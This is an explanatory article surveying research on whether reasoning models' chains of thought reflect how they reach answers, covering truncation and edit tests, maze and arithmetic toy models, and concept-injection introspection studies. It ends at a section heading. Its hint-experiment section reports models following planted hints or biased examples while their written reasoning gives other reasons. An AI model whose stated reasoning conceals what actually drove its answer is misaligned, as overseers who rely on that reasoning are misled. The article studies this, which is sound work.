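The reasoning models of 2026 write much longer chains of thought. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models, three from the Qwen3 family and two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family, on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. The researchers cut each model's reasoning at every tenth of its length, gave each partial version back to the model with a marker that ends the reasoning, and recorded the probability of each answer option.

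Accuracy rose as the models received more of their reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, it went from between 31 and 42 percent with no reasoning to between 49 and 73 percent with all of it. To find out whether length or style could explain the gains, the researchers substituted other text of the same length:

| Text given to the model | Change in accuracy compared with no reasoning, in percentage points |
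|---|---|
| Its own reasoning | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| Its reasoning about a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| Its own reasoning with the tokens shuffled | +0.3 to +10.8 |

This is strong evidence that these models' answers depend on the content of their reasoning, but weaker evidence that they depend on every part of it. A chain of thought usually states its conclusion near the end, so the model may just be copying that conclusion. The steepest gains came in the last 40 percent of the text, which fits this explanation. Similarly, reasoning about a different question may have lowered accuracy because it ended with the wrong letter.

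Mistaken reasoning also affected other models. Ballon and colleagues gave a model part of the reasoning that had led another, usually weaker, model to a wrong answer. On GPQA Diamond, after reading 80 percent of that reasoning, the second model gave the same wrong answer 50 to 66 percent of the time when it had to answer immediately, and 30 to 57 percent of the time when it could continue reasoning first.

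### Training on irrelevant reasoning

Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University asked whether the written steps have to be relevant for a model to benefit from them. In ordinary reasoning, it is often unclear whether a sentence is a valid step. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, therefore used mazes of 30 × 30 squares and a standard search algorithm called A\*. The algorithm repeatedly explores the square *n* with the lowest value of

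*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

where *g* is the number of steps from the start and *h* is an estimate of the distance left to the goal. A trace, the record of each square the algorithm considers, serves as the written reasoning, and a program can check every line of it.

The researchers trained small transformers, with about 380 million weights, from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some models learned from each maze's correct trace and solution. Others learned from swapped traces, in which each maze kept its correct solution but came with an unrelated maze's trace. The researchers counted any legal path to the goal as correct, even if it was not the shortest.

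| Training data | Solved, same type of maze | Solved, cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Branching mazes, solutions only | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Branching mazes, correct traces | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Branching mazes, swapped traces | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls, correct traces | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Randomly placed walls, swapped traces | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they did at least as well on these mazes as the models trained on correct traces. Accuracy fell when the researchers swapped only some of the traces, then recovered as the swapped share approached 100 percent. The researchers suggest that a consistent pattern in the training data matters more than correct content.

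Even the models trained on correct traces wrote invalid traces for 2 percent of the branching mazes they solved and 19 percent of the random-wall mazes they solved. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final path then raised accuracy on the random-wall mazes from 56 to 89 percent, while the share of solved mazes with a valid trace fell from 81 to 43 percent. A single error makes a trace invalid, so many of the invalid traces may have been mostly right.

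These results are compatible with the finding that reasoning about a different question does not help, because the models were trained differently. Qwen3 and gpt-oss had learned to write relevant reasoning and then received irrelevant text, while the swapped-trace models had never seen a relevant trace, so nothing in their training would have taught them to use one. The maze experiment shows that accuracy can improve greatly without relevant steps, but not that models trained on relevant steps ignore them.

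It is also unclear why the irrelevant traces helped. They might work like filler, or predicting them during training might teach the model something general about mazes. Removing the traces when testing the trained models would help distinguish between these explanations.

### The effect of a single step

A model might use some of its steps and ignore others. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured the effect of individual steps in mathematical reasoning. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, stopped the text there, and made the model answer immediately. Let *y* be the answer the model gives after its full chain of thought, *s* the original step and *s*′ the altered one. *C* stands for the earlier steps, and *C*′ for the same steps with their numbers altered too. The score is

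½ |P(*y* | *C*, *s*) − P(*y* | *C*, *s*′)| + ½ |P(*y* | *C*′, *s*) − P(*y* | *C*′, *s*′)|

The first half of the score measures whether the model needs this step when the earlier ones are intact, and the second half whether the step can lead the model to the answer when the earlier ones are wrong. If, to use invented numbers, altering the step lowers the probability of the answer from 0.95 to 0.93 in the first case and from 0.40 to 0.10 in the second, the score is (0.02 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.16.

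Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, nearly 60 percent of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35 percent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 percent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some of these steps were checks of earlier work that the model then ignored.

These figures probably overstate how much of the text is useless. Suppose the second of twenty steps sets up the right equation. A model forced to answer at that point would probably fail with or without the equation, so the step would score close to zero even if all the later steps build on it. Later steps did tend to score higher, as one would expect if the method undervalues early ones. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method is approximate and may miss some causal routes.

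The researchers also found that removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps left accuracy mostly intact, while removing high-scoring steps quickly lowered it. But the remaining steps already contained the results of the deleted ones, so the test shows that the model did not need to reread the deleted steps. It doesn't show whether the model could have written the later steps without them.

A training experiment avoids this problem. After further training on 300 shortened chains of thought, Nemotron3-Nano-30B used 488 tokens per MATH problem instead of 732, and its accuracy stayed at 88 percent. The reduction is given as 66 percent in the paper's abstract, but it is actually a third. At least a third of this model's original writing was therefore unnecessary.

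### When an edit changes what it measures

All these tests rely on the assumption that a model treats an altered step as it would have treated the original. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, found that this is not always true. They had GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers in a fixed format. For 111 + 435, the first step is 111 + 400 = 511 and the next is 511 + 30 = 541. If the model relies on the written 511, changing it to 611 should change the next total from 541 to 641.

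Across five types of step, the model followed such edits to its reasoning 39.3 percent of the time on average. Even when it only had to copy the final sum from its reasoning, it gave the original sum instead of the altered one about half the time. It must have had another way to get the answer, such as recalculating it from the question.

The researchers then let the model continue writing after an edit and examined 60 of the results by hand. In 73 percent, the model pointed out the error and corrected it. In another 23 percent, it reached the right answer without mentioning the error, sometimes through an invented calculation such as "252 + 500 - 325" in place of 252 + 175. In 3 percent, it carried the error through to a wrong answer.

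A model that ignores an edited step may be correcting a mistake, as a careful reasoner would, so ignoring the edit is weak evidence of post-hoc reasoning. Kang and colleagues tested this further by giving the model text with an altered step but forcing it to attend to earlier tokens as it had in runs without errors. On one of the addition steps, this raised the share of answers that followed the edit from 21 to 73 percent. When they used attention patterns from other runs that contained errors, the share was 15 percent, so forcing the attention pattern does not by itself explain the rise.

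The model apparently detects the error and relies less on that part of the text. The tests that insert mistakes or alter numbers may therefore underestimate how much a model relies on its own unedited reasoning. Three-digit addition is also easy enough for the model to do without writing out the steps, so it can more easily abandon a faulty one.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Hint experiments test the third question more directly. Researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model chooses that answer much more often with the hint, the hint must have influenced it. The researchers can then check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

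Lanham and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Miles Turpin and colleagues put biased examples in the prompt, such as a set in which option A is always correct. The models gave answers that fitted the bias, but their chains of thought gave other reasons and did not mention it. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that reasoning models also used planted hints without acknowledging them.

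These results show that a chain of thought can leave out a real cause of the answer, but they do not show that the written steps had no effect. A hint towards answer A might lead the model to write arguments for A, and those arguments might then lead it to choose A. The answer would then depend on the text even though the text omitted the hint. The experiments also use prompts designed to mislead, so they cannot show how often models omit important influences in ordinary use.

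### What the written text does

Melanie Mitchell summarised the evidence for Quanta Magazine in three points: reasoning models are more accurate, the text they write does not necessarily reflect what happens inside them, and much of that text can be removed. The experiments support all three, though how much text can be removed depends on the model and the problem.

Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval" is an attempt to explain these findings. He thinks the written tokens make it more likely that the model will retrieve something useful from its training, much as a person might mumble words to jog their memory. Related words may help, but it hardly matters what they are. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, put the idea more formally. For a task *T*, there may be some additional text *A* for which

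P(correct | *T* + *A*) > P(correct | *T*)

and training teaches the model to produce such text. They point out that *A* does not have to make sense to a human reader. That is true, but *A* could also be a correct solution, worked out step by step. The formula fits both views, so the useful question is which texts actually help.

Problems that models can solve only by writing out the steps are a good test. On Ryan Greenblatt's longer chains of facts, filler helped far less than writing out the steps did. If almost any words could help a model recall the facts, filler should have helped more. These questions seem to require the particular intermediate answers, such as the age at which someone died. A model may retrieve each fact from memory, but it uses the text to combine them. This is evidence that the content of the steps matters, though the maze results show that it can matter little for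 models trained in an unusual way.

When a model cannot solve a problem without writing, the text must contain the information the model needs to carry from one step to the next. This makes it harder for the model to leave out an essential intermediate result, but the text could still omit a hint or a bias that influenced the answer. It could also hold information in a form that people cannot read. Lanham and colleagues found no sign of this when they reworded their model's reasoning, but that model dates from 2023.

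Sébastien Bubeck's main reply to the critics was that they tested obsolete models. He was responding to Apple's puzzles, though he was also dismissive of the critical papers of mid-2025 in general. His objection is fair against relying on Lanham and colleagues' figures today, and the maze models are tiny. It is weaker against the research on single steps, which covers models with up to 1.1 trillion weights.

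Newer models may waste fewer words, but the problem may well persist because reinforcement learning usually rewards the final answer rather than an accurate account of how the model found it. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta that he doubts it encourages faithful reasoning. Bubeck is more confident and says that anyone can read the chain of thought behind OpenAI's unit distance proof.

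### What outsiders cannot check

For that proof, OpenAI released a rewritten summary that two people produced with the help of Codex. Quanta reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were all withholding the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models in mid-2026. Even an accurate summary cannot show the exact words the model wrote before its answer.

When outside researchers can see only a summary of a model's reasoning, they cannot cut the chain of thought short, alter a step and feed the result back, or measure how many steps affect the answer. They have to run these tests on models whose full reasoning is available, such as Qwen3 and gpt-oss, and the results may not apply to the leading commercial models. They can still plant a hint in a question and see whether a commercial model's answer changes. But if the summary does not mention the hint, they cannot tell whether the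 full reasoning did.

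## Training small models on known data

Researchers who train a model from scratch using only data they generated know exactly how each test problem differs from the training data. The experiments with mazes and Othello used this method.

The drawback is that these models are small and narrowly trained. A transformer trained only on invented arithmetic may learn it differently from one trained on much of the internet. Such experiments are good evidence of what next-token prediction can produce, but weaker evidence of what commercial models have learned.

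### Problems longer than any in training

In Part 2.1 of the *Physics of Language Models* series (2024), Tian Ye, Allen-Zhu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic word problems. Each problem states, in randomly ordered sentences, how some quantities depend on others, and asks for one of those quantities. In one problem, each dance studio has 17 school daypacks, each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks, and the number of film studios at Central High is the sum of those two numbers. To keep the arithmetic easy, numbers wrap around at 23, as on a 23-hour clock, so 17 + 13 = 7. The training solutions calculate only the quantities the answer needs, one per sentence.

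The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, on problems that took up to 21 operations. No test problem shared a solution template with a training problem, so none could be solved by changing the names and numbers in a training solution. The model solved 99.5 percent of new problems with 21 operations, 96 percent with 28 and 84 percent with 32, and a program checked every step. It could not have looked up the solutions, because there are at least 90 trillion templates at 21 operations, far too many for a model of this size to store.

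The model also left out unnecessary steps. Suppose *X* = 3 + 2, *E* = 3 + *X* and *Y* = *X* + 2, and the question asks for *Y*. *E* isn't needed, and on standard problems the model almost never calculated such quantities. To find out when the model determined which quantities were necessary, the researchers added a quantity's name after the problem and used a nearly linear probe to predict whether the answer depended on it. Before the model had written any of the solution, the probe was right 99.6 percent of the time on problems with 21 operations and 95.5 percent with 32. Probes on an untrained network were less accurate.

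A probe can find information that a model doesn't use, but here the probe's errors often matched the model's. When the researchers replaced the original question with one about another quantity, the model sometimes calculated a quantity it didn't need. In about 80 percent of these cases on the harder problems, the probe had already classified the unneeded quantity as necessary.

Depth affected accuracy more than size did. On problems with 32 operations, a 20-layer model solved 87 percent, while a 4-layer model with about twice as many weights solved 27 percent. Deeper layers were also better at identifying necessary quantities several steps away from the question, as expected if the model traces the dependencies back layer by layer.

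### The mirage

Zhao, Tan and colleagues reached a much more negative conclusion in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025). Their test system, DataAlchemy, uses two operations on strings of letters. F1 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPL into NCCY. F2 moves the first letter to the end, turning APPL into PPLA. A typical problem applies two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string before its answer. Given APPL and told to apply F1 and then F2, it should write NCCY and then CCYN.

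| Test problems | Entire solution correct |
|---|---|
| Same combinations of operations as in training | 100% |
| New combination of familiar operations | 0.01% |
| Combination that includes an unfamiliar operation | 0% |
| Strings of 3 or 5 letters, after training on 4 | 0% |

Models trained only on two-operation problems also failed on problems with one or three operations, and inserting meaningless tokens into the question lowered accuracy. The errors closely matched patterns in the training data. When given strings of a new length, models added or dropped letters to restore the length used in training. When asked to apply F1 twice, they wrote the correct intermediate string but then seemed to apply F2. Zhao and colleagues call chain-of-thought reasoning a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

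The model's failure to apply F1 twice may be due more to the training data than to chains of thought. The model had seen only three combinations: F1 then F2, F2 then F1, and F2 twice. The rule "after F1, always apply F2" fits all three, so nothing in training discouraged this shortcut. A similar shortcut would fail constantly on the word problems, which have trillions of templates. The model learned the missing combination quickly once examples of it made up about 0.015 percent of the training data.

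Zhao and colleagues also support their view with a theorem:

test error ≤ training error + 2*B*Δ + a sampling term

Here *B* is the largest possible error, and Δ measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the test problems differ from the training problems. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the error, so it does not imply that errors will occur. If none of the test problems appeared in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2*B*, twice the largest possible error, so the theorem allows any result, including perfect accuracy.

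### Whether toy models tell us about large ones

The blogger Sean Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objects that a model with about 600,000 weights is too small to support conclusions about reasoning models. He also argues that applying a fixed list of operations is computation rather than reasoning, because the model never has to choose between approaches or abandon one that isn't working. The study doesn't compare the model with people, who also do badly outside their field.

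The revised paper largely answers the objection about size. It includes models with up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and fine-tuned versions of LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B. On new combinations, LLaMA3-8B got 8.5 percent right and Qwen3-14B got 0.01 percent. But a large model fine-tuned on a few combinations of two unexplained labels can still use the same shortcut. The objection about choice is also fair. The word problems at least require the model to decide what to calculate, and the small model did well on them.

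An example from a commercial model is less persuasive. According to The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*, the researchers cited a Gemini model that correctly reasoned that 1776 was a leap year but then concluded that it was not. The Decoder's writer found that GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the question easily.

DataAlchemy also leaves out reinforcement learning, which is how developers usually train reasoning models. Other controlled experiments suggest that reinforcement learning helps if the model has already seen some combined steps. In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025), a model that had practised two operations only separately got none of their combinations right, and reinforcement learning did not help. It did help when pretraining included a modest share of combined examples. *Select and Improve* (2026)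 reports that reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to problems with more than two parts, but only if earlier training had included two-part problems. It also cites an earlier finding that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports large gains across different numbers of steps on string problems much like DataAlchemy's, after training on written solutions that combined operations.

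### From memorising to combining

How long a model trains can matter as much as what it trains on. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), Wang, Yue and colleagues trained an 8-layer transformer on about 40,000 invented facts and many of their two-step combinations. They then tested it on other combinations without letting it write out intermediate steps.

After 14,000 training steps, the model got over 99 percent of the training data right but had never exceeded 9.2 percent on new combinations. When training continued for about 50 times as long, accuracy on new combinations became almost perfect, a delayed generalisation called grokking. A researcher who had stopped at 14,000 steps would reasonably have concluded that the model was looking up memorised answers.

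Early in training, the model seemed to link each question directly to its answer. Patching showed that the answer later came to depend strongly on a hidden state in layer 5 that held the bridge entity, the result of the first step.

Wang and colleagues explain the model's change from memorising to a two-step method by how much each method has to store. In one experiment, the training data had 7.2 combinations for every fact they were built from. Memorising them would mean storing more than 310,000 items, while the two-step method needs at most two copies of each fact, or about 80,000 items. Training also penalised large weights, which favours the method that stores less. With 18 combinations per fact, the delay largely disappeared, and the model reached 96.7 percent accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding more data at the same ratio of combinations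 to facts did not speed up generalisation relative to memorisation.

After 2 million training steps, the model still could not combine facts that it had only seen separately. Models in the later experiments with invented facts had a similar limit.

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) extended this to longer chains, such as the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer. In their larger dataset, each person had 20 relations to other people. The table gives the smallest training set they tried that produced more than 80 percent accuracy on new questions.

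| Steps | Training questions | Share of all possible questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

After training on 1 million four-step questions, the model's accuracy was only 6.3 percent. With 2 million it was 100 percent, although the model had seen only an eighth of the possible questions, so it wasn't recalling stored answers. The amount of training data needed seems to depend on the number of possible combinations rather than the number of steps. When the researchers allowed only one relation at each of the first two steps, 20,000 questions were enough for four-step chains.

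Yao and colleagues also found representations of the intermediate people in successively deeper layers, and longer chains required more layers. Teaching shorter chains first reduced the amount of data needed, but the amount still grew with chain length. This need for data may partly explain why commercial models do so badly on four-step questions when they can't write anything down, since ordinary text contains few examples of any particular chain.

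### How far back the model has to look

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, treat the two as ends of a spectrum. They argue that a model's place on it depends on *c*, the number of recent tokens needed to predict the next one. For example, a model trained on solutions that give the new equation after every operation needs only the latest equation to choose its next step. If the solutions list only the operations, such as "subtract 10 from both sides", each step depends on everything before it.

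If *c* is small, all the possible solutions can be drawn as routes through a de Bruijn graph. Each point in the graph is a string of *c* tokens, and each link adds a token at the end and drops the first. Many routes share links, so a model that has learned the links can follow routes it has never seen. If the training examples are random routes, the expected number needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the routes is at most

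number of links / ε

With 1,000 links and ε = 0.05, this is 20,000 examples, even if there are trillions of routes. In experiments, small transformers learned more than 95 percent of the routes after training on as few as one in 100 billion of them. But when the researchers relabelled the tokens to hide this structure without changing it, the models learned the visible transitions instead of the pattern behind them, and needed far more examples.

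Nadgir and colleagues then fine-tuned a small Qwen model to solve equations:

| What the training solutions contained | Percent correct |
|---|---|
| Operations, with the new equation after each one | 97.3 |
| Operations only | 58.7 |
| The answer only | 56.4 |

Listing the operations barely helped. A similar experiment on stories about people's beliefs suggests that the advantage of writing the equations does not come only from producing more text. In that experiment, models that tracked the situation after every event got 86.6 percent right, while models that wrote almost as much without recording the full situation got 43.8 percent.

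Step-by-step models were also easier to disrupt. The researchers sometimes replaced the model's next operation with a random one, such as adding 5 to both sides, which a careful solver could undo. When they did this 30 percent of the time, the model that wrote every equation solved 190 problems, and the one that listed only operations solved 428. The second model was less affected because its answers depended less on the steps it wrote. Even without interference, 16.6 percent of its correct answers came after incorrect steps.

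The researchers also tested the larger Qwen3-14B on ordinary benchmarks while letting it attend only to the question and its most recent tokens. On grade-school arithmetic, it kept 75 percent of its usual accuracy with a window of 70 tokens, although its solutions were typically around 1,000 tokens long. With 70 randomly chosen earlier tokens instead, it solved none of the problems. This is good evidence that recent text matters most, but weaker evidence that older text doesn't matter, because each recent token could draw on the tokens before it and so pass along older information through the layers.

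### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

A model can make accurate predictions without learning the rules behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits from their shapes, but Isaac Newton's law of gravitation applied to other problems as well. The researchers wanted to know whether the model had learned anything like Newton's law.

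They used what they call an inductive-bias probe, which tests how a model generalises from a small amount of new data. Consider a counter that starts on the first of five squares in a row. The moves "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both leave it on the second square. The probe works as follows:

1. Give each square a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the model to predict the label from a small set of move sequences.
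3. Test it on other sequences, and repeat with new labels many times.

If the model uses squares to make its predictions, sequences that end on the same square should get the same prediction, and sequences that end on different squares should often get different ones. This test measures how the model uses its knowledge when it learns something new, which an ordinary probe does not.

For planets, the labels were functions of their masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The orbit model generalised poorly. The researchers also fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force, which should follow

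*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. They then had a program search for the formula that best fitted the model's predictions. It found a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not even include distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

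This comparison was somewhat unfair because a planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so the transformer had little information from which to infer the mass. That could explain some of the errors in the size of the force, but not why the formula didn't include distance.

Othello models also did poorly on the probe. When the researchers fine-tuned models to reconstruct the board, the models' incorrect boards often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the correct ones. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to group positions by which moves could come next, since that was all their original training required. The result suggests that an Othello model's representation of the board may not carry over to new tasks, which does not contradict the earlier evidence that the model uses it to choose moves.

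Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the orbit model's failure to its setup. The original setup split each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the model had to learn which tokens were close together in space, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to make the model less sensitive to its own small errors. Their transformer fitted ellipses to the whole orbit, as Kepler did, when it had a long attention window, but it developed internal representations of Newtonian forces when the window was limited to the most recent positions. The shorter window suits Newton's law, under which a planet's last two positions are enough to predict the next one if they are close together in time. The researchers chose it because they knew the physics, so their result shows that a transformer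 can learn such a law, but not that it would find one without help.

Next-token training can therefore produce any of the three mechanisms. Wang and colleagues' model went from lookup to structured computation with no change in its training goal, while training on DataAlchemy's narrow examples produced heuristics that failed on slightly different problems. The outcome depends on which mechanisms work well on the training data and on how long training continues.

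## Whether self-reports reflect internal states

Asking a large model how it solved a problem is easier than investigating its mechanism, but its answer may not reflect what it did. Training text is full of people describing their thoughts, so a model that only predicted text would also describe its own thinking fluently. Scientific American reports that Claude, when asked how it had solved an equation, gave a textbook explanation that did not match its internal activity. Chains of thought that leave out a hint the model used raise the same doubt.

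A model's wrong explanation of how it reached an answer doesn't show that it failed to reason. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic has said that people may not know how they do mathematics in their heads either. To test whether a model can report its internal states, researchers need a fact about those states that the model could not infer from its training text, the prompt or its own earlier words.

### When the text gives the answer away

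In 2025, Li Ji-An and colleagues picked a direction in the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B and labelled sentences by how strongly the hidden states pointed along it. After seeing some labelled examples, the model labelled new sentences with accuracy well above chance. They took this as evidence that the model could monitor its own activity.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found a simpler explanation for this result. One direction came from a probe for unethical behaviour, and the sentences described everyday actions, such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried", so a model could get that direction's labels right by judging the actions. When Singh and colleagues fitted the probe to random labels, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label. For directions found without a probe, a simple classifier that saw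 only the input words did at least as well as the model. Llama might still have some access to its hidden states, since an arbitrary direction may be hard to report even with such access, but the original result is no longer good evidence for it.

### Models that predict their own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models how they would behave in hypothetical situations, such as whether they would give an even or an odd number if asked to continue "1, 4, 6". The researchers then gave the model the sequence in a separate run and compared its answer with its prediction. They asked for a property of the answer because a model asked for the answer itself could ignore the hypothetical wording and simply continue the sequence.

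At first the models did about as well as if they had always given the most common response. After training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent. But it might only have learned from the examples that it tends to give, say, even numbers, which any other model could learn from them too.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict its own behaviour, and trained GPT-4o to predict Llama's behaviour from the same number and mix of examples. GPT-4o is generally the stronger model, so it should have predicted Llama at least as well if Llama knew only what the examples contained. Instead, Llama was 17 percentage points more accurate. In another test, the researchers changed a model's behaviour through further training that included no self-prediction, and the model's predictions about itself followed the new behaviour. If the model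 had been relying on memorised facts about its old behaviour, it would have kept predicting the old behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may simulate itself, computing internally what number it would write and then checking whether that number is even. This would be a two-step calculation in the hidden states, like answering a question that combines two facts, and would not require a separate ability to observe those states. It would also fit the models' difficulty predicting long outputs such as stories, which they cannot produce in a single pass.

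GPT-4o is an imperfect control because it may have done worse only by being less similar to Llama. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a finding by Siyuan Song and colleagues that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, but have no further advantage when predicting themselves. Song and colleagues also asked models whether sentences were grammatical. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a model's answers tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities.

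### Injecting a concept

In 2025 Lindsey devised a test in which the researcher creates the internal state that the model has to report. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) likens it to neurosurgery. The method, concept injection, is a form of steering:

1. Record the hidden state at one layer just before the model responds to "Tell me about bread." Subtract the average hidden state for the same request about other words. The difference, *v*, represents bread.
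2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into it and will do so on some trials. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
3. While the model reads the question and answers, add *v* to the hidden states at the same layer, at a chosen strength.
4. Ask the same question without an injection to measure false alarms.

The prompt is the same with and without an injection, so the model can't use it to tell whether a concept was injected. But if an injection makes the model start talking about bread, for example, the model could infer the injection from its own reply. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, identified the concept correctly and stayed coherent.

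Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded on about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. It gave no false alarms in 100 runs without an injection. (A model with a true false-alarm rate of 3 percent would manage that about one time in twenty.)

Claude detected injected concepts best at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. It often missed weak injections, while strong ones took over its reply. With "dust" injected strongly, for example, it described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one. When Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" at a later layer, Claude said it detected nothing, used the word by accident in the next sentence, and only then reported an injected thought.

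### Conditions for a grounded report

Lindsey sets four conditions for calling a self-report introspective:

- *Accuracy*: the report is true.
- *Grounding*: the report depends on the state it describes and would change if the state changed. A model that calls itself a transformer is right, but it may only be repeating what it learned in training.
- *Internality*: the state does not affect the report by way of the model's own text. A model that notices it keeps writing about bread, and concludes that someone has steered it, fails this condition.
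- *Metacognitive representation*: the model registers something about the state before reporting it. An injection could make a model complete "I am thinking about" with "love" merely by raising the score of that word.

Comparing runs with and without injections tests accuracy and grounding, and requiring the report to come before the word tests internality. Lindsey did not demonstrate the remaining condition directly. The yes-or-no question gives some indirect evidence for it, because a tendency to write "love" would not by itself lead a model to report detecting something.

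### A push towards "yes" or towards the word

An injection might make the model more likely to say yes to any question. To check, Lindsey injected the same vectors while Claude answered unrelated questions to which it normally says no, and it did not say yes more often. The injection might also make Claude more likely to mention the injected concept, such as bread, and claiming to detect a thought about it may be the easiest way to do so. Lindsey changed the prompt to let Claude talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and Claude still detected injections in 18 percent of 50 trials.

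*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, 2026) reports stricter tests of whether open models can detect concept vectors injected into their activations. In one, the prompt rewarded detection but penalised any mention of a concept, and the models still detected some injections without false alarms. In another, the researchers injected the difference between two concepts' vectors and, separately, the opposite of that difference. If detection depended on a single "yes" direction, at most one of the two injections could trigger it. Both triggered it for 23.3 percent of pairs among concepts that Gemma 3 27B detected fairly often. A single direction still explains part of the effect. Detection fell from 66.1 to 39.0 percent when the researchers replaced only the part of the vectors along the direction that separated detected from undetected concepts.

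They also traced a mechanism in which features that respond to injections suppress features that favour a default "no". After pretraining alone, Gemma could not detect injections and reported one about 40 percent of the time whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo, the ability to detect injections appeared with preference training, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

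Later training may also teach models to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed a direction associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and its false-alarm rate from 0 to 7.3 percent. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Qwen model denied any injection although the logit lens showed signs of one in its hidden states. When the prompt included accurate information about how models might introspect, detection rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it has no access to a state.

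### Detecting something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3 235B reported an injection in up to 53.9 percent of its coherent replies but named the right concept in at most 13.9 percent. For Llama 3.1 405B, the maximums were 31.7 and 12.9 percent. Neither model falsely reported an injection in the control runs, but there were only 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

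They also used control questions closer to the original, such as asking Qwen during an injection whether it detected a thought injected into another model. At many layers it answered yes as often as it did about itself, a bias that Lindsey could have missed by using unrelated questions. Even at a layer that passed this check, Qwen answered 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It also answered yes 16.3 percent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than the rate for the real question at the same layers, so the bias explains some of the detections but apparently not all of them.

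The wrong guesses suggest that Qwen detected injections without identifying the concept. Of 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 percent were "apple", whatever the researchers had injected. When they stopped the injection just before the reply began, the detection rate hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often, especially after injections in later layers. The model seems to detect that something is unusual, while continuing the injection during the reply seems to make the right word more likely.

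Pearson-Vogel and colleagues dispute the idea that models detect only generic noise. With the more informative prompt, their model's answers carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. Perfect identification would give about 3.17 bits (log₂ 9). Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can raise a concept's probability directly, without the model recognising it. This is a good objection, and it applies to any test that asks a model to name what the researcher has just made it more likely to name.

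### Strange prompts as a control

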